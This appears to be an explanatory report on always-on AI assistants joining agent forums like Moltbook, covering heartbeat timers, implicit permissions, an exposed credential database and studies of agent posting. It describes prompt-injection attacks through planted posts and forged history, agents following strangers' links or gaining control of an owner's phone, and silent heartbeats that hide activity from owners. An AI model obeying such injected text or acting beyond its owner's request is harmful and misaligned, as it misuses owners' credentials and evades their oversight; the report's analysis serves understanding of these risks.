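# AI assistants talking to one another in persistent group threads, and who oversees them

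## How an assistant comes to talk to other assistants unasked

An AI agent is a program built on a language model that takes actions through tools, such as posting to a website, sending email or running commands. An assistant is an agent that works for a particular person or firm, its owner, and uses that owner's accounts. Unlike older chatbots, which only respond when somebody types a message, an assistant can run for months, wake on a timer and write in a forum or chat channel where other people's assistants read and reply. The first large forum for assistants, Moltbook, opened in January 2026, and *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar et al., 2026) counted more than 120,000 agents posting there within forty days. Other meeting places are private and much smaller. In both, an exchange can begin without any owner asking for it and continue without any person reading it. Who oversees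 the exchange, or could, depends largely on how the assistant came to join it.

Most of the agents on Moltbook run on OpenClaw, a free, open-source program that the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger first published in November 2025. Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026), in *From Agent-Only Social Networks to Autonomous Scientific Research*, trace it to a weekend project that relayed WhatsApp messages. Within about ten weeks it worked with 15 or more messaging services and could operate a web browser and run commands. OpenClaw has no language model of its own, so the owner connects it to one from a model developer such as Anthropic or OpenAI, or to one on the owner's machine.

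### The parts of an always-on assistant

The assistant relies on a program that keeps running after a conversation ends. According to OpenClaw's *Gateway architecture*, this program, the Gateway, is a single long-lived process that holds all the connections to messaging services, and the operating system can restart it automatically if it stops. The owner talks to the assistant through WhatsApp, Telegram, Slack, Discord or a similar service, where other people and their assistants also hold conversations.

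A skill is a text file of instructions that an owner installs to give the agent a new ability. The article *Agents Unleashed* mentions dozens that come with the installation, including some for reading and sending email. Owners can download more from ClawHub, a public registry where Weidener and colleagues found over 5,700 in early 2026.

Language models keep nothing from one call to the next, so the assistant's memory consists of files too. Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents*, a guide to the software, lists the main ones: SOUL.md for personality and values, AGENTS.md for rules of conduct, MEMORY.md for what the agent should remember long term, and a folder of daily notes. The agent updates its own memory files as it works.

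The heartbeat is a timer that wakes the agent at set intervals to work through a checklist. OpenClaw's *Heartbeat* gives a default interval of 30 minutes, or an hour for owners who connect to Anthropic's models with a login or token. At each beat the Gateway sends the model a fixed prompt telling it to read HEARTBEAT.md if the file exists, "follow it strictly", and answer HEARTBEAT_OK if nothing needs attention. The documentation's examples are modest (urgent email, an upcoming meeting, a blocked task). If the checklist file exists but is empty, the program skips the beat. If the file is missing, the beat goes ahead and the model decides what to do, which is probably the reverse of what most owners would expect.

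All of this goes into the context window, the text a model has before it when it writes its next output. Only this text and what the model learned in training can influence that output. In *What Do AI Agents Talk About?*, Dube, Zhu and colleagues (2026) broke down the context window of one representative Moltbook agent. They estimated that it held about 25,300 tokens (words or pieces of words) of fixed text before any forum post was added. This included about 9,600 tokens of general instructions, 8,000 of tool descriptions, 3,750 recording the agent's own forum activity, 3,430 of identity, memory and checklist files, and 500 of instructions fetched from the forum. A typical post of 200 tokens made up less than 0.8% of the total. The figures would differ for an agent with longer memory files, but anyone trying to make sense of a thread from the forum sees only the posts, not the fixed text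 that made up most of the agent's input.

### Three permissions

An assistant needs network access, a credential to post with, and a standing instruction to take part before it can join a conversation that nobody told it to join. A credential is a password, key or token that lets its holder act as a given account. Owners provide all three during setup, often through a step they took for another reason. Implicit permission is access that results from a setup step without the owner specifically deciding to grant it.

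OpenClaw is of little use without a network connection, because its Gateway has to reach the owner's chat services and, in most set-ups, a model on a company's servers. The same connection reaches any public website. OpenClaw's maintainers list using network services and running arbitrary shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) among the things an assistant can do. In the standard configuration for a single trusted user, those commands run without a prompt for approval, and the sandbox, an enclosed environment that limits what a command can touch, is off until the owner turns it on. The maintainers say they left out the prompt deliberately, for ease of use. An owner who only wanted help with a calendar has therefore also let the assistant send requests to the whole web, and may not have realized it.

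An assistant usually gets the credentials to message others when its owner connects it to a chat service. To reach the assistant through Telegram, Discord or Slack, the owner puts a token for that service into OpenClaw's configuration; for WhatsApp, the Gateway keeps the login data in a file on disk. The owner does this to send the assistant messages, but the token does not record that purpose. According to OpenClaw's *Security*, an agent with the messaging tool can by default send messages to conversations and chat services other than the one its owner is using. OpenClaw restricts incoming messages far more. On most channels, a stranger who writes to the assistant gets a pairing code instead of an answer, and group chats have to be on a list.

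According to OpenClaw's *Skills*, an owner can enter a service's key once, beside the skill that uses it. The program then supplies the key every time the agent runs, including when the timer starts the run. On Moltbook, an agent can register its own account, which a person then confirms.

The standing instruction is the easiest of the three permissions to give without noticing. Zerhoudi and colleagues reproduce the line that Moltbook's skill has the agent add to its own HEARTBEAT.md. If 30 minutes have passed since the last check, the agent is to fetch a file from Moltbook's server and follow it. The owner only installs the skill; the agent adds the line, and the timer was already running. Moltbook's operator can then change the agent's instructions at any time by rewriting the file. OpenClaw's maintainers advise owners to read third-party skills before enabling them and to treat them as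 untrusted code. That is sound advice, but reading this skill before enabling it doesn't show an owner what the file will contain later.

OpenClaw ships with default rules about speaking in public. One version of its standard instructions requires the agent to ask before sending emails, tweets, public posts or anything else that leaves the machine. The reworded version, in OpenClaw's *AGENTS.md template*, allows the agent to do freely whatever the user asked for, including posting, but its "ask first" list opens with public or outbound actions. At each wake-up, the model has to interpret that text to decide whether an owner who installed a forum's skill has "asked for" posts on that forum. The maintainers describe this kind of guidance as soft and reserve the word "hard" for limits that the software enforces.

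Owners do seem to have decided that their assistants should join the network. The documentation is public and fairly blunt about the risks, and a person who installs a skill for a social network of agents presumably wants an agent on it. Installing the skill is weaker evidence that the owner chose the two hundredth comment, written at four in the morning in reply to an agent the owner has never heard of, under instructions that somebody else revised after the installation. Granting network access and the credential is little evidence of either decision, because owners would have granted both anyway for ordinary errands.

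### From one installation to 336 wake-ups a week

Once an owner installs such a skill, the assistant wakes on a schedule without any further action from the owner. A heartbeat every 30 minutes wakes it 48 times a day, or 336 times a week. An hourly heartbeat wakes it 24 times a day, or 168 times a week. At one heartbeat every four hours, the interval that Weidener and colleagues report for Moltbook, it wakes 6 times a day, or 42 times a week.

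These figures are maximums. The program delays a heartbeat when the agent is busy, and an owner can limit heartbeats to certain hours, though there is no limit by default. A window from 9 a.m. to 10 p.m. leaves 26 heartbeats a day. The agent may also wake, find nothing to do, and not post. Weidener and colleagues cite an analysis that found no reliable four-hour rhythm in the posts on Moltbook, so the published interval is a poor guide to how much any agent wrote. It does determine how many times an agent could have written something without a person prompting it.

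The owner may hear little of this. By default, OpenClaw sends the owner no message after a heartbeat, and its chat history hides both the heartbeat prompts and the bare HEARTBEAT_OK replies. An agent could therefore comment on a forum, reply HEARTBEAT_OK and leave almost nothing in the owner's usual chat window. The transcript stored on the owner's disk can still contain the whole run, but the owner has to know to open it. Heartbeats also add to the owner's bill. OpenClaw's maintainers estimate that a heartbeat carrying the full conversation history uses around 100,000 tokens, which comes to 4.8 million a day at 48 heartbeats. They recommend a setting that starts each heartbeat in a fresh session, which reduces its use to between 2,000 and 5,000 tokens but leaves the agent without the earlier conversation.

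Many messages between assistants serve a task set by an owner, as when an owner asks for a lunch appointment and the assistant writes to a colleague's assistant to compare calendars. Such an exchange has a natural end, and someone is waiting for the result and will notice if it is odd. When no task is set, the talk has no natural end, nobody is waiting for a result, and there is no task against which to judge whether a message was relevant. Some cases are harder to classify. An agent can create scheduled jobs that keep running after the original chat has finished, and a checklist item such as "look for urgent email" may lead it into a long correspondence with another agent that was only doing the same. A workable test is whether the owner, shown the message, could name the task it belonged to.

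### What a lasting thread adds

A persistent group thread is a shared conversation that stays open, keeps its history and lets many agents read and add to it. One agent's output becomes another's input. For example, agent A posts at 10:00. Agent B wakes at 10:10, finds the post in its context window and replies. At 10:30, A wakes and reads B's reply, along with anything eight other agents have added. Ten agents on a 30-minute heartbeat have a combined 480 chances a day to add to the thread.

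The thread also holds a longer record than the agents in it keep. Dube and colleagues distinguish three levels of memory in OpenClaw: the current session, which they describe as discarded after each cycle; daily notes, which the agent writes only when it explicitly saves something; and the long-term file. Posts that an agent reads in a feed enter only the session, so on this account each agent loses the discussion almost at once, while other agents go on reusing and altering what is on the platform. They studied a version from February 2026, and their description may be too strict for the default settings. According to documentation from a few months later, a heartbeat runs in the agent's main session with the earlier conversation attached, so a post read at ten o'clock could well still be in view at half past. Once the session expires, the agent is left with its saved notes, but it can still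 read the whole thread, including its own old posts. If an owner uninstalls the assistant, its posts stay in the thread, and agents installed a month later can still act on them.

A thread is also a channel for prompt injection, in which someone writes text so that an agent reading it will treat it as an instruction. OpenClaw's maintainers say nobody has solved this problem. They designed the program for one trusted owner, and they warn that if several people can message an agent that has tools, each of them can direct how it uses the same permissions. In a group of assistants, most of the text comes from strangers' agents, and the model reading it holds its owner's credentials.

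### What oversight would consist of

Oversight of such a conversation has four parts. Seeing means being able to read the text, during the exchange or afterwards. Understanding means being able to tell what the agents were doing and why, and the posts alone aren't enough for this if most of what is in each agent's context window comes from outside the thread. Stopping means being able to end the exchange, or one agent's part in it, soon enough to matter. Answering for it means having to explain what happened and put right any harm. Someone can have one of these without the others. For example, a visitor to a public forum can read every post but has no power to intervene.

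The owner is the obvious candidate for all four. Transcripts of the agent's sessions are stored on the owner's disk, and the owner can set the heartbeat to zero, remove the skill or revoke the token. But the owner sees only their own agent's side of the exchange, plus whatever it read of the others, and can stop only that agent. The site operator can see the whole thread and can delete it or block accounts, but has no access to the private files and instructions behind each post. Blocking an account also leaves the agent running and free to post somewhere else.

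What the model developer can see depends on where the model runs. If it runs on the developer's servers, the developer receives every context window, including the instructions, which is more than the site operator ever gets. But these arrive as separate requests from separate customers, and nothing necessarily marks them as parts of one conversation. If the model runs on the owner's machine, the developer receives nothing. The owner, the site operator and the developer can each blame the others for a post, because the account was the owner's, the instruction to post came from the site, and the developer trained the model that wrote the post.

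A public authority, such as a regulator or a court, can demand records and decide who is liable, but usually long after the event and only if somebody kept the records. The remaining candidate is an automated monitor, a program that reads threads or transcripts and flags or blocks problems. Unlike a human reader, it can keep pace with ten agents that run every half hour, or with ten thousand. Somebody still has to run it, give it access to the text and decide what it may shut down, and they bear any blame for what it misses.

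## Moltbook: what owners allowed when their assistants joined

Moltbook is a discussion site modelled on Reddit, where AI agents write the posts and comments and people may only read them. The entrepreneur Matt Schlicht launched it on 28 January 2026. According to *Moltbook, the Reddit for bots, alarms the tech world* (Huamani, 2026), Schlicht wanted his agent to do more than answer his email, so he used it to help code a site where bots could spend their spare time with other bots. Meta Platforms, the owner of Facebook, bought Moltbook on 10 March 2026 (*The Moltbook Observatory Archive*, 2026).

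### Joining, step by step

An owner could enrol an assistant by sending it one message, which asked it to read the site's skill file and follow the instructions for joining. The owner didn't have to open the file. The software developer Simon Willison copied the message's wording from the home page two days after the launch and reproduced it in *Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now* (2026).

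ClawHub's *Moltbook*, an early copy of the skill, contains the instructions that the agent read at the time. The agent downloads the skill and its companion files, which cover the periodic routine and private messages, into a folder on the owner's machine. It then registers by sending a name and a short description to Moltbook's server. Zerhoudi and colleagues' study of the site notes that this takes a single unauthenticated call, so the sender doesn't have to prove who or what it is. The server returns a link for the owner and an API key, which is the agent's credential for everything it later does on the site. The skill recommends saving the key in an ordinary text file.

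The owner's second and last job is to claim the agent. In the early copy, the owner does this by opening the link and posting a verification message on X. Zerhoudi and colleagues, whose data run to March, also describe an email check. According to the skill, accountability rests on this claim, with one bot per X account and each human responsible for what their bot does.

The agent then adds to its own checklist the standing instruction to fetch heartbeat.md from Moltbook's server and follow it. In the early copy, the checks are at least four hours apart.

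An agent that joined could post, comment, vote, follow other agents, send private messages, and open and moderate new communities. The early copy limited it to one post every 30 minutes and 50 comments a day, so a single message from the owner could lead to as many as 48 posts and 50 comments a day. Owners could sign up an agent without specifying which subjects were acceptable or what it might disclose. One post that Willison quoted included the owner's first name and phone model and described how the agent had gained remote control of the phone.

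### Agreeing to text that did not exist yet

An owner who reads the copy of heartbeat.md in the skill folder sees only the instructions from the day of installation. The agent fetches the server's current version at each check, so by approving the skill once, the owner also approved whatever the operator wrote there later.

ClawHub's automatic security scan labelled the early copy suspicious for this reason, among others. The scan report suggests that cautious owners ask for a fixed, numbered version instead. ClawHub's *Molt Skills*, a scan of a later copy, adds that the review did not cover the remote text, so the scanner was no better placed than the owner to judge it. Snyk's *moltbook* (2026), an audit from 19 March, raised the same objection and rated the skill a medium risk.

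The operator used this power. Zerhoudi and colleagues compared archived copies of the site's instruction files and found six changes in about five weeks. On 5 February, for example, the operator shortened the interval between checks from four hours to 30 minutes.

The remote file also influenced how much owners heard about their agents. Glama's *Moltbook*, a third-party summary of the early routine, lists a final step in which the agent notifies its human only when needed. The examples are a private-message request that needs approval, a controversial mention, an account problem and a question that only the human can answer. Ordinary posts are not among them. Because this step was in a file on Moltbook's server, the operator could change when agents notified their owners.

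Owners could grant narrower permission. According to the early copy of the skill, an agent without a heartbeat can visit when its human asks. ClawHub's later scan recommends turning on the heartbeat routine only if the owner wants autonomous participation, and requiring approval before the agent posts, comments, votes or joins a community. But to choose either option, the owner had to study a file that only the agent was asked to read when joining.

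Willison wrote on 30 January that owners had better hope the person running the site never turned on them and nobody broke in. By the end of the next day, two security researchers had separately found the site's database open to anyone.

### The open database

Jameson O'Reilly, a hacker who looks for and reports security flaws, had already written to Schlicht about an earlier problem and offered to help. Schlicht replied that he was going to give everything to AI. About a day later, having heard nothing more, O'Reilly came across the database. 404 Media's *Exposed Moltbook Database Let Anyone Take Control of Any AI Agent* made the flaw public on 31 January. Its reporters saw the list of keys and, with O'Reilly's permission, used the flaw to change his agent's account.

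Gal Nagli of the cloud security firm Wiz independently found the same fault. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* explains that Moltbook kept its data in Supabase, a hosted database service, and that the code every visitor's browser loads contained a key to the database. This is normal for Supabase, but the site's owner must set rules for which rows of each table a visitor may read or change. Moltbook had no such rules in force, so the public key gave access to everything. Schlicht had said publicly that he wrote none of the site's code and left it to AI. O'Reilly told 404 Media that two short database statements would have protected the keys.

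The database held 1.5 million API tokens, one for each registered agent, along with about 35,000 email addresses, the codes owners used to claim their agents, and 4,060 private conversations between agents. Some of the conversations contained credentials for other services, including OpenAI keys in plain text, so the fault in the forum exposed those too. Wiz is inconsistent about who shared the keys. It writes in one passage that agents did, and in another that users did, believing the messages were private.

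The flaw also gave outsiders write access, which Nagli proved by replacing the text of an existing post with a test message. According to Wiz's timeline, Moltbook's team closed the holes in stages during the night.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 31 January, 21:48 | Wiz contacts Moltbook's maintainer |
| 22:06 | Wiz reports the exposed keys and email addresses |
| 23:29 | Moltbook secures the tables of agents, owners and site administrators |
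| 1 February, 00:13 | Moltbook secures private messages, notifications, votes and follows |
| 00:31 | Wiz finds that outsiders can still change any post |
| 00:44 | Moltbook blocks outside changes |
| 00:50 | Wiz finds more open tables, one with over 29,000 email addresses |
| 01:00 | Moltbook secures the remaining tables |

The last fix came less than three hours after the first report, which is quick for a site that was four days old. Neither Wiz nor 404 Media establishes when the exposure began or whether anyone else had already copied the keys.

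A copied key would have kept working until Moltbook replaced it. In Gizmodo's *It Turns Out ‘Social Media for AI Agents’ Is a Security Nightmare*, O'Reilly explained that cancelling all the keys would have locked every agent out, and that Schlicht could not have sent new ones unless he had recorded a way to reach each owner. O'Reilly assumed that the old keys were still valid. Some people have since claimed that Moltbook reset them all, but neither 404 Media's article nor Wiz's report mentions a reset.

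### Speaking as someone else's assistant

Anyone with an agent's key could post, comment and send messages as that agent. Moltbook's server identified agents by their keys, so nothing obvious would have caused it to treat these messages differently from the agent's own, and the public thread would have looked normal.

The owner would have had even less evidence of an impostor's post, which would have appeared on the site without a matching run in the transcripts on the owner's disk. To discover it, the owner would have had to compare the agent's public profile with those transcripts, post by post. OpenClaw's heartbeats are silent by default, so the owner had no reason to start checking.

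O'Reilly described a worse possibility to Gizmodo. Agents on Moltbook read their own past posts and tend to trust them, so an attacker with the key could write instructions into an agent's history, and the agent might follow them at its next visit as though they were its own earlier decisions. The real assistant would then be acting on the attacker's instructions with its owner's credentials. The attack would be well suited to assistants that rely on the site for a record of what they said. Many of the agents reading the site had access to their owners' files, passwords and online accounts, as Roytburg (2026) stresses in *Top AI leaders are begging people not to use Moltbook*. O'Reilly did not report that anyone had carried out such an attack.

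The exposure also undermined the promise that humans would answer for their bots. If something harmful appeared under an agent's account during those days, the agent's owner could say that somebody else might have posted it, whether or not the agent had written it. The site's records could not prove who wrote it, because outsiders had been able to alter those too.

### Eighty-eight agents to an owner

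Wiz found about 17,000 human owners in the database, while Moltbook advertised 1.5 million agents. Wiz concluded from this average of 88 agents per person that the site was largely people operating fleets of bots, but the figures are not enough to support that conclusion.

Many of the accounts were probably empty registrations, since a short program could repeat the unauthenticated call any number of times. Nagli had done this himself, although reports differ on how many accounts were involved. eWeek's *Inside Moltbook* cites a post in which he said he had registered 500,000 accounts with a single agent. According to Fortune (2026), he said he could register a million in minutes, and Huamani reports that he had directed his agent to register a million. Wiz's own report gives the ratio without mentioning any of these accounts. If all of them were in the 1.5 million, removing 500,000 lowers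 the ratio to about 59, and removing a million lowers it to about 29.

Even the lower figures assume that every remaining account belonged to one of the 17,000 known owners. O'Reilly told Gizmodo that owners had verified only a little over 16,000 accounts. Under the rule of one bot per X account, that is roughly one agent for each known owner, plus about 1.47 million accounts with no confirmed owner. A few people may well have run dozens of bots each, but the ratio of accounts to owners isn't evidence that they did. Registration also doesn't show that an agent was active. According to the early skill, an agent is activated only after its owner has claimed it, and a collection of 19,802 posts from the first 72 hours included only 8,827 different agents.

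By 6 June 2026 the site was counting verified agents separately, and listed 206,839 of its 2,895,874 registered agents as verified. That is about 7%, compared with roughly 1% at the end of January. The verified count is more useful for judging oversight, because someone has at least come forward for those accounts. It is still weak evidence that a person is paying attention, since verification happens once and shows only that someone controlled an account on X that day. It may not even show that a human did. According to Gizmodo, O'Reilly had earlier tricked Grok, xAI's chatbot, into creating and verifying its own Moltbook account.

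### Credentials in public posts

The database leaked because the operator made a mistake. Agents could also leak secrets by posting them. Zerhoudi and colleagues searched their collection of 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments for strings that looked like credentials or personal details, then tested the results where they could, for example by trying a key with the service that would have issued it.

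The search turned up three distinct secret keys for Amazon's cloud service, four GitHub tokens, four keys for the payment company Stripe and one for Google Cloud. There were also two private encryption keys, 12 login tokens, 12 API keys of unknown type and 55 apparent passwords. In total, the search found 93 different strings of these kinds in about eight million items, along with 159 possible credit card numbers and 1,237 distinct email addresses.

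Zerhoudi and colleagues did not confirm that any of the credentials worked. They caution that some keys were several days old when tested, so the owners could have cancelled them by then, and that they had no way to test the passwords or login tokens. Searching by pattern also misses secrets in an unusual form and counts made-up examples in posts about programming. With those reservations, the public leaks look small beside the 1.5 million tokens in the open database, which was a greater risk to owners than an indiscreet assistant.

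### Instructions planted in posts

Other participants could also try to steer an assistant by prompt injection. The earliest measurement is in *Risk Assessment Report Moltbook Platform & Moltbot Ecosystem* (2026), by Riegler and Gautam, two researchers at the Simula laboratory in Oslo. They counted 506 injection attacks in the 19,802 posts from the first 72 hours, or 2.6%. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Lessons from Moltbook*, the examples included text that could push an agent into upvoting posts, following accounts or calling other software.

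One actor produced 86% of the manipulative content that Riegler and Gautam found, and 61% of the attempts in a related category that they call API injection. Riegler said in Simula's *New security risks emerge when AI agents interact at scale* that the most prolific manipulators had been told to behave this way. The security firm Permiso also found agents acting on instructions to attack other agents, according to SecurityWeek's *Security Analysis of Moltbook Agent Network*. Some urged readers to delete their accounts, and others promoted cryptocurrency schemes or claimed authority they did not have. In such cases there is a person to hold responsible, if anyone can trace the account to its owner.

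The measured share of posts that try to instruct other agents depends heavily on the definition. *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook* (2026) used a word list to find instructions that might prompt another agent to act, and found them in 7,173 of 39,026 posts (18.4%). That count includes harmless advice as well as attacks. *Agents in the Wild* (2026) lists prompt injection as one of seven kinds of attack, separate from hidden instructions, social engineering and others that a looser count might include. *The Moltbook Observatory Archive*, a later and larger collection, contains 9,247 posts with prompt injection. It describes them as having emerged organically, meaning that they were not made up for a test, though the agents may still have been told to write them.

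None of these counts measures how often agents obeyed, but a test by the security firm Zenity comes closer. According to The Decoder's *Moltbook, the thriving social network for AI agents*, Zenity's researchers published posts in various communities on the site, with links to a page they controlled. Within a week they recorded more than 1,600 visits from over 1,000 separate agent endpoints in more than 70 countries. They concluded that each visit came from an agent that had read a post during its heartbeat and followed the link on its own. In their laboratory tests, crude injections failed but posts that told a story worked, so a count of obvious attacks may miss the ones most likely to succeed.

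Zenity's researchers deliberately went no further than a harmless request to open a link, which is much less serious than handing over a password. But the visits took the agents off Moltbook to a page that a stranger had chosen. When the agents joined, their owners were asked about a forum account, and those who had left web access unrestricted had no further chance to refuse the visits.

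## Moltbook: what the agents said and how much of it was their own

Moltbook became famous in its first week for posts in which agents seemed to found a religion, plan a private language and turn against people. Readers could not tell whether an agent had written such a post unprompted, its owner had ordered it, or a person had pasted in their own text. Several research teams have since collected hundreds of thousands or millions of posts to find out. They largely agree that the agents hardly conversed. It is much less clear how many agents wrote unprompted, and the main attempt to measure this has serious faults.

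### The posts that made the site famous

The religion was Crustafarianism, a play on the lobster theme of the OpenClaw software. Its founding post, on 29 January, announced that the Church of Molt was open and that 63 Prophet seats remained. Other posts discussed a language that people could not read, or declared humanity obsolete. Elon Musk called the site "the very early stages of the singularity". Ning Li's *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) recounts these reactions but adds that some of the evidence was fake. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI-risk non-profit, traced several of the most widely shared screenshots to people's marketing accounts or to posts that never existed on the site.

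Early visitors also found many agents discussing their everyday work. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Best Of Moltbook*, a blogger's tour of the site in its first days, the most upvoted post described a routine coding job done well. The second most upvoted, written in Chinese, complained about context compression, in which an agent shortens its record of earlier work to save space. The agent called its forgetfulness embarrassing and said it had registered a second account after forgetting the first. Another agent described what it was like to switch to a different language model, and an assistant that reminds an Indonesian family to pray replied with an Islamic view.

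The blogger behind Astral Codex Ten told an agent to take part in Moltbook, and its comments resembled the others there, which shows that a model can write such comments without being told what to say. Comments also arrived too fast for people to have typed them all. But owners could do anything from letting their agents write freely to giving them finished text to post, and the blogger warns that any particularly interesting post might have started with a person.

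Most of the famous themes were rare. In Li's keyword counts for the days before the site went offline on 31 January, Crustafarianism appeared in 0.51% of posts, hostility to humans in 0.43% and secret languages in 0.75%. Consciousness was far more common, at 10.2%, and phrases such as "my human" appeared in 17.2% of posts.

### How little conversation there was

Zerhoudi and colleagues, at the University of Passau, measured how often agents replied to one another in a 40-day collection of 1.31 million posts and 6.7 million comments. Nearly 60% of the posts received no comments. In the threads that did, 91.4% of post authors never came back to comment, whereas Reddit authors join in roughly 30–40% of their own threads. In 85.6% of the threads, every comment replied directly to the original post. Only 0.5% went three levels deep.

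The researchers drew a link from one agent to another whenever the first had responded to the second. Of the 1.15 million links, 3.3% were reciprocated, compared with 22% to 60% on human platforms. Li found 1.09% in a smaller sample, so the low reciprocity does not depend on one team's data.

The researchers used a language model trained on human debates and social media to label how each comment related to the post above it. The model labelled 64.6% of comments as having no argumentative link to the post, 34.2% as supporting it, 1.3% as rephrasing it and 0.01% as disagreeing with it. A joke, a welcome or a request for details can respond to a post without arguing for or against it, so Zerhoudi and colleagues go too far where they describe the 64.6% as having no connection in content. The near absence of disagreement is more striking. The researchers list a flattering tone among the habits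 that come from the models, since it persisted through every change in the site's instructions.

Some of these numbers reflect the site's design. Until about 1 March, the routine that Moltbook gave its agents had no step for checking replies to their own posts, so many agents may never have seen those replies. Half of all first comments came within 55 seconds. That speed does not rule out reading and composing, although Zerhoudi and colleagues say it does. A model can read a post and answer it in seconds, and if 10,000 agents wake every half hour at staggered times, five or six wake every second. Scripts are a better explanation for the busiest accounts, one of which performed 58,995 actions with a median gap of 0.012 seconds.

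In the largest community, "general", 64.1% of posts were automated commands for creating cryptocurrency tokens. These commands made up about 40% of all posts on the site. Scripts also inflated the number of comments. Li found that four accounts had written 32.4% of the comments in an early sample, almost all on 5 February. When two or more of them commented on the same post, the median gap between them was 12 seconds, and Li concludes that one person controlled all four.

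Dube and colleagues found the same flat threads in a separate collection of 2.8 million comments, 94.7% of which replied directly to a post. They classed 47.9% of the comments as greetings, promotion or stock phrases, and could not assign a topic to another 14.4%. The agents' posts had more substance, with only 4.7% this thin.

Garcia (2026), in *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, takes a more favourable view, based on over 4 million posts and 19 million comments. The site-wide statistics resemble those of human communities: a few agents and posts attract most of the activity, and interest in a post fades over time in a similar way. However, upvotes and discussion size do not rise together as they do among people. These findings are compatible with the flat threads. A feed that favours popular posts can concentrate attention on a few of them even if nobody reads carefully, so a human-looking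 distribution is weak evidence that the agents were holding conversations.

### Topics and toxicity

To measure what the agents wrote about, Zerhoudi and colleagues started from 44,376 posts that two human experts had labelled by topic and harmfulness, with a check by OpenAI's GPT-5.1. They turned each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, found 20 typical lists for each label, and gave each new text the label of the typical list closest to its own. They labelled about 394,000 posts and 2.1 million comments this way.

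The most common topic was agents' identity, memory and consciousness, at 22.5% of these items, followed by abstract opinion (21.4%), technology (20.7%) and promotion (16.9%). Economic topics, mostly tokens and deals, made up 8.4%, socializing 8.2%, spam 1.6% and politics 0.3%.

On the harm scale, 39.2% of items were safe and 33.3% were "edgy", meaning ironic or mildly provocative. Another 17.3% were manipulative, 7.2% were malicious (scams, privacy leaks and instructions for abuse) and 3.1% were toxic (insults, harassment or hate). Nearly half of the economic items were labelled malicious. Ten accounts produced 20.5% of the manipulative, malicious and toxic items combined.

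The 27.6% total for harmful items is probably less reliable than it looks. All the hand-labelled examples were posts, but 84% of the items the method labelled were comments, which are shorter and often generic. "Manipulative" is also a broad class that includes excessive affection and anti-human rhetoric as well as demands for obedience, so a gushing welcome could be put in the same class as an attempt to command readers.

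### A test based on timing

Li, a management researcher at Tsinghua University, tried to separate agents that people had prompted from agents acting alone. An OpenClaw agent wakes at regular intervals, called a heartbeat, so its unprompted posts should be fairly evenly spaced, while a person may tell an agent to post at any moment. Li measured the spacing with the coefficient of variation (CoV), the standard deviation of the gaps between an agent's posts divided by the mean gap.

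Suppose one agent posts after gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours. The mean gap is 4 hours and the population standard deviation is 0.71 hours, so the coefficient of variation (CoV) is 0.71 ÷ 4 = 0.18. A second agent posts after gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours. Its mean gap is also 4 hours, but its standard deviation is 5.20 hours, so its CoV is 1.30. Li's method would classify the first agent as autonomous, because its CoV is below 0.5, and the second as human-influenced, because its CoV is above 1.0.

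Li collected 226,938 posts by 55,932 agents over 14 days. The method can classify only agents with at least five posts, which excluded 82% of them. Of the 9,838 that remained, 15.3% counted as autonomous, 54.8% as human-influenced, and 29.9% as somewhere in between.

Li had no posts of known origin against which to check the timing test. Promotional language, phrases that suggest a completed assignment and exaggerated talk of being an AI were about equally common whatever an agent's timing. The characteristics of the owner's X account showed no relationship with timing either. Li infers that the signals capture separate kinds of human involvement. That may be so, but neither of the other two signals supports the timing test.

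### The shutdown as evidence

The main evidence comes from a shutdown after the site's database was exposed. Li says it lasted 44 hours and that Moltbook then reset every agent's credentials, so owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. Li takes this as confirmation that irregular agents have people behind them.

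Ning Li's dates for the outage are a problem, because they put the site offline from 17:35 UTC on 31 January to 13:25 on 3 February, which is nearly 68 hours. A return at 13:25 on 2 February would make it 43 hours and 50 minutes. The earlier date also fits the activity better. A separate study, *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026), counts 19,753 agents in the site's comment network on 2 February, and Ning Li's own figures include 101 comments that day from the four scripted accounts. If the site did return on the 2nd, the "first six hours" in Ning Li's analysis began a day after the site came back.

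Li's account of what happened next is also inconsistent. Li writes in one passage that human-run agents returned first, but in another that heartbeat-driven agents resumed before people re-engaged, because they needed no manual work. The second passage gives the autonomous share as 47.9% for 3–6 February. Li did the study in under three weeks with heavy use of AI tools, and warns that errors may remain.

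Even with the dates corrected, the shutdown would be weak evidence about who chose the posts. If every owner had to reconnect an agent by hand, the agents of attentive owners would return first, but an attentive owner might still let the agent choose all its own posts.

### What else makes timing irregular

Several ordinary causes could make an unprompted agent look irregular. The calculations below are this report's own, based on the definition of the CoV, and are not findings of Li or the other researchers.

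Li's 15.3% may undercount unprompted agents, because an agent that wakes on schedule, reads the feed and usually decides not to post would fail the test of a CoV below 0.5. Suppose an agent wakes at fixed intervals and posts with probability p at each heartbeat. The number of heartbeats from one post to the next has a mean of 1/p and a standard deviation of √(1−p)/p, so the CoV is √(1−p). That is about 0.71 for an agent that posts on half its heartbeats and 0.95 for one that posts on a tenth of them. The CoV falls below 0.5 only if the agent posts on more than 75% of its heartbeats.

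Random skipping alone does not explain the 54.8%, because the CoV it produces, √(1−p), never exceeds 1, although the CoV of a short run of posts can exceed 1 by chance. The shutdown could explain some of it. An agent with ten gaps of exactly 4 hours and one of 44 hours has a CoV of 1.51, so an agent that posted regularly except during the shutdown would count as human-influenced. Li describes removing gaps shorter than one second but mentions no adjustment for the shutdown.

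The site's operator also cut the recommended check-in interval from four hours to 30 minutes on 5 February, in the middle of Li's study. An agent that followed both schedules exactly, with ten four-hour gaps and then a hundred 30-minute gaps, would have a CoV of 1.23.

Regular timing doesn't prove independence either. A simple script can publish a person's text every four hours, and an owner can instruct an agent to promote the same token at every heartbeat. Unlike Li, Zerhoudi and colleagues took irregular timing as a sign of automation, because the accounts they studied posted in rapid bursts separated by long silences. Of the 100 most active accounts still running near the end of their study, 99 had a CoV above 0.7. Both results can be correct, since Zerhoudi and colleagues counted comments and very short gaps, which Li left out. Together they show that a program can produce irregular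 timing as easily as a person can.

The test detects whether an agent kept a steady schedule but cannot determine who chose the words, so 15.3% is not a sound estimate of the share of agents writing on their own.

### Where the famous themes began

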